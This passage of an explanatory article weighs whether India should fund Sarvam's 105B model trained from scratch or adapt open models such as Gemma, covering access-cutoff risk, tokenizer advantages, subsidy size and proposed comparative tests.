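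It is unclear whether the result can compete. Krishnadevan (2026), in *India's Sovereign AI Push Gets a Tailwind from Sarvam's Round*, calls the $234 million "a drop in the ocean" by the standards of the leading laboratories. Smaller open models outscored Sarvam 105B in outside tests, so increasing model size alone won't close the gap.

### Is a national model worth building?

The case for domestic models starts with the risk of losing access to foreign ones. In June India asked the United States for assurances against abrupt cutoffs of advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude, according to the news agency ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026). A hospital system built on a foreign company's online service stops working if that service does. Business Today's *Sarvam's Vivek Raghavan on why sovereign AI is no longer optional* (2026) reports his argument that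 India must invest in its own models, computing and talent. The government seems to agree. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported on 9 November that it may ask sectors such as defence and aerospace to prefer Indian models.

A downloaded copy of Gemma or DeepSeek is as safe from a cutoff as a downloaded copy of Sarvam 105B. The risk of losing access is a reason to avoid depending on foreign online services, and open weights already address that risk. Training from scratch protects against the narrower risk that foreign laboratories stop releasing good open models. India would then need people who know how to train one, and that takes time to learn. This is the strongest reason for the subsidy, and it holds even if the 105B is never the best choice for a customer. Training from scratch also lets an Indian developer choose its own tokenizer, which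 is why the 105B needs so few tokens for Odia, and know exactly what is in the training data. Sarvam hasn't published that data, so at present only Sarvam knows what is in it.

The case against training a national model from scratch is that adapting a stronger model costs far less and may serve users better. Gemma 4 31B is free and beat Sarvam 105B on most of the Indian-language tests that NVIDIA and AI4Bharat ran. Sarvam's own work with Mistral Small also supports adaptation, since further training fixed most of that model's weakness on romanized maths problems. And a national model reduces dependence on foreign models only if people use it. Dhruvaraj cites estimates that ChatGPT had 330 million monthly users in India in May.

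Sarvam's reported subsidy so far is about 1 per cent of the Mission's budget, a small and reasonable price for a team that can train a 105-billion-parameter model. This wouldn't automatically justify a much larger subsidy for the next model.

Sarvam, or someone with its data, could test the language argument for training from scratch by training Gemma 4 31B further on the Indian-language text used for the 105B. Outsiders could then compare the two models on quality and on cost per Hindi or Odia conversation. If the adapted Gemma won clearly, language would no longer be a reason to train from scratch, and supporters would have only the insurance argument left. Token Factory could also provide evidence, since its customers choose between the 105B and seven rivals. Sarvam has published the daily traffic for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and the same figure for the 105B would show how many customers choose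 it when nobody requires them to.
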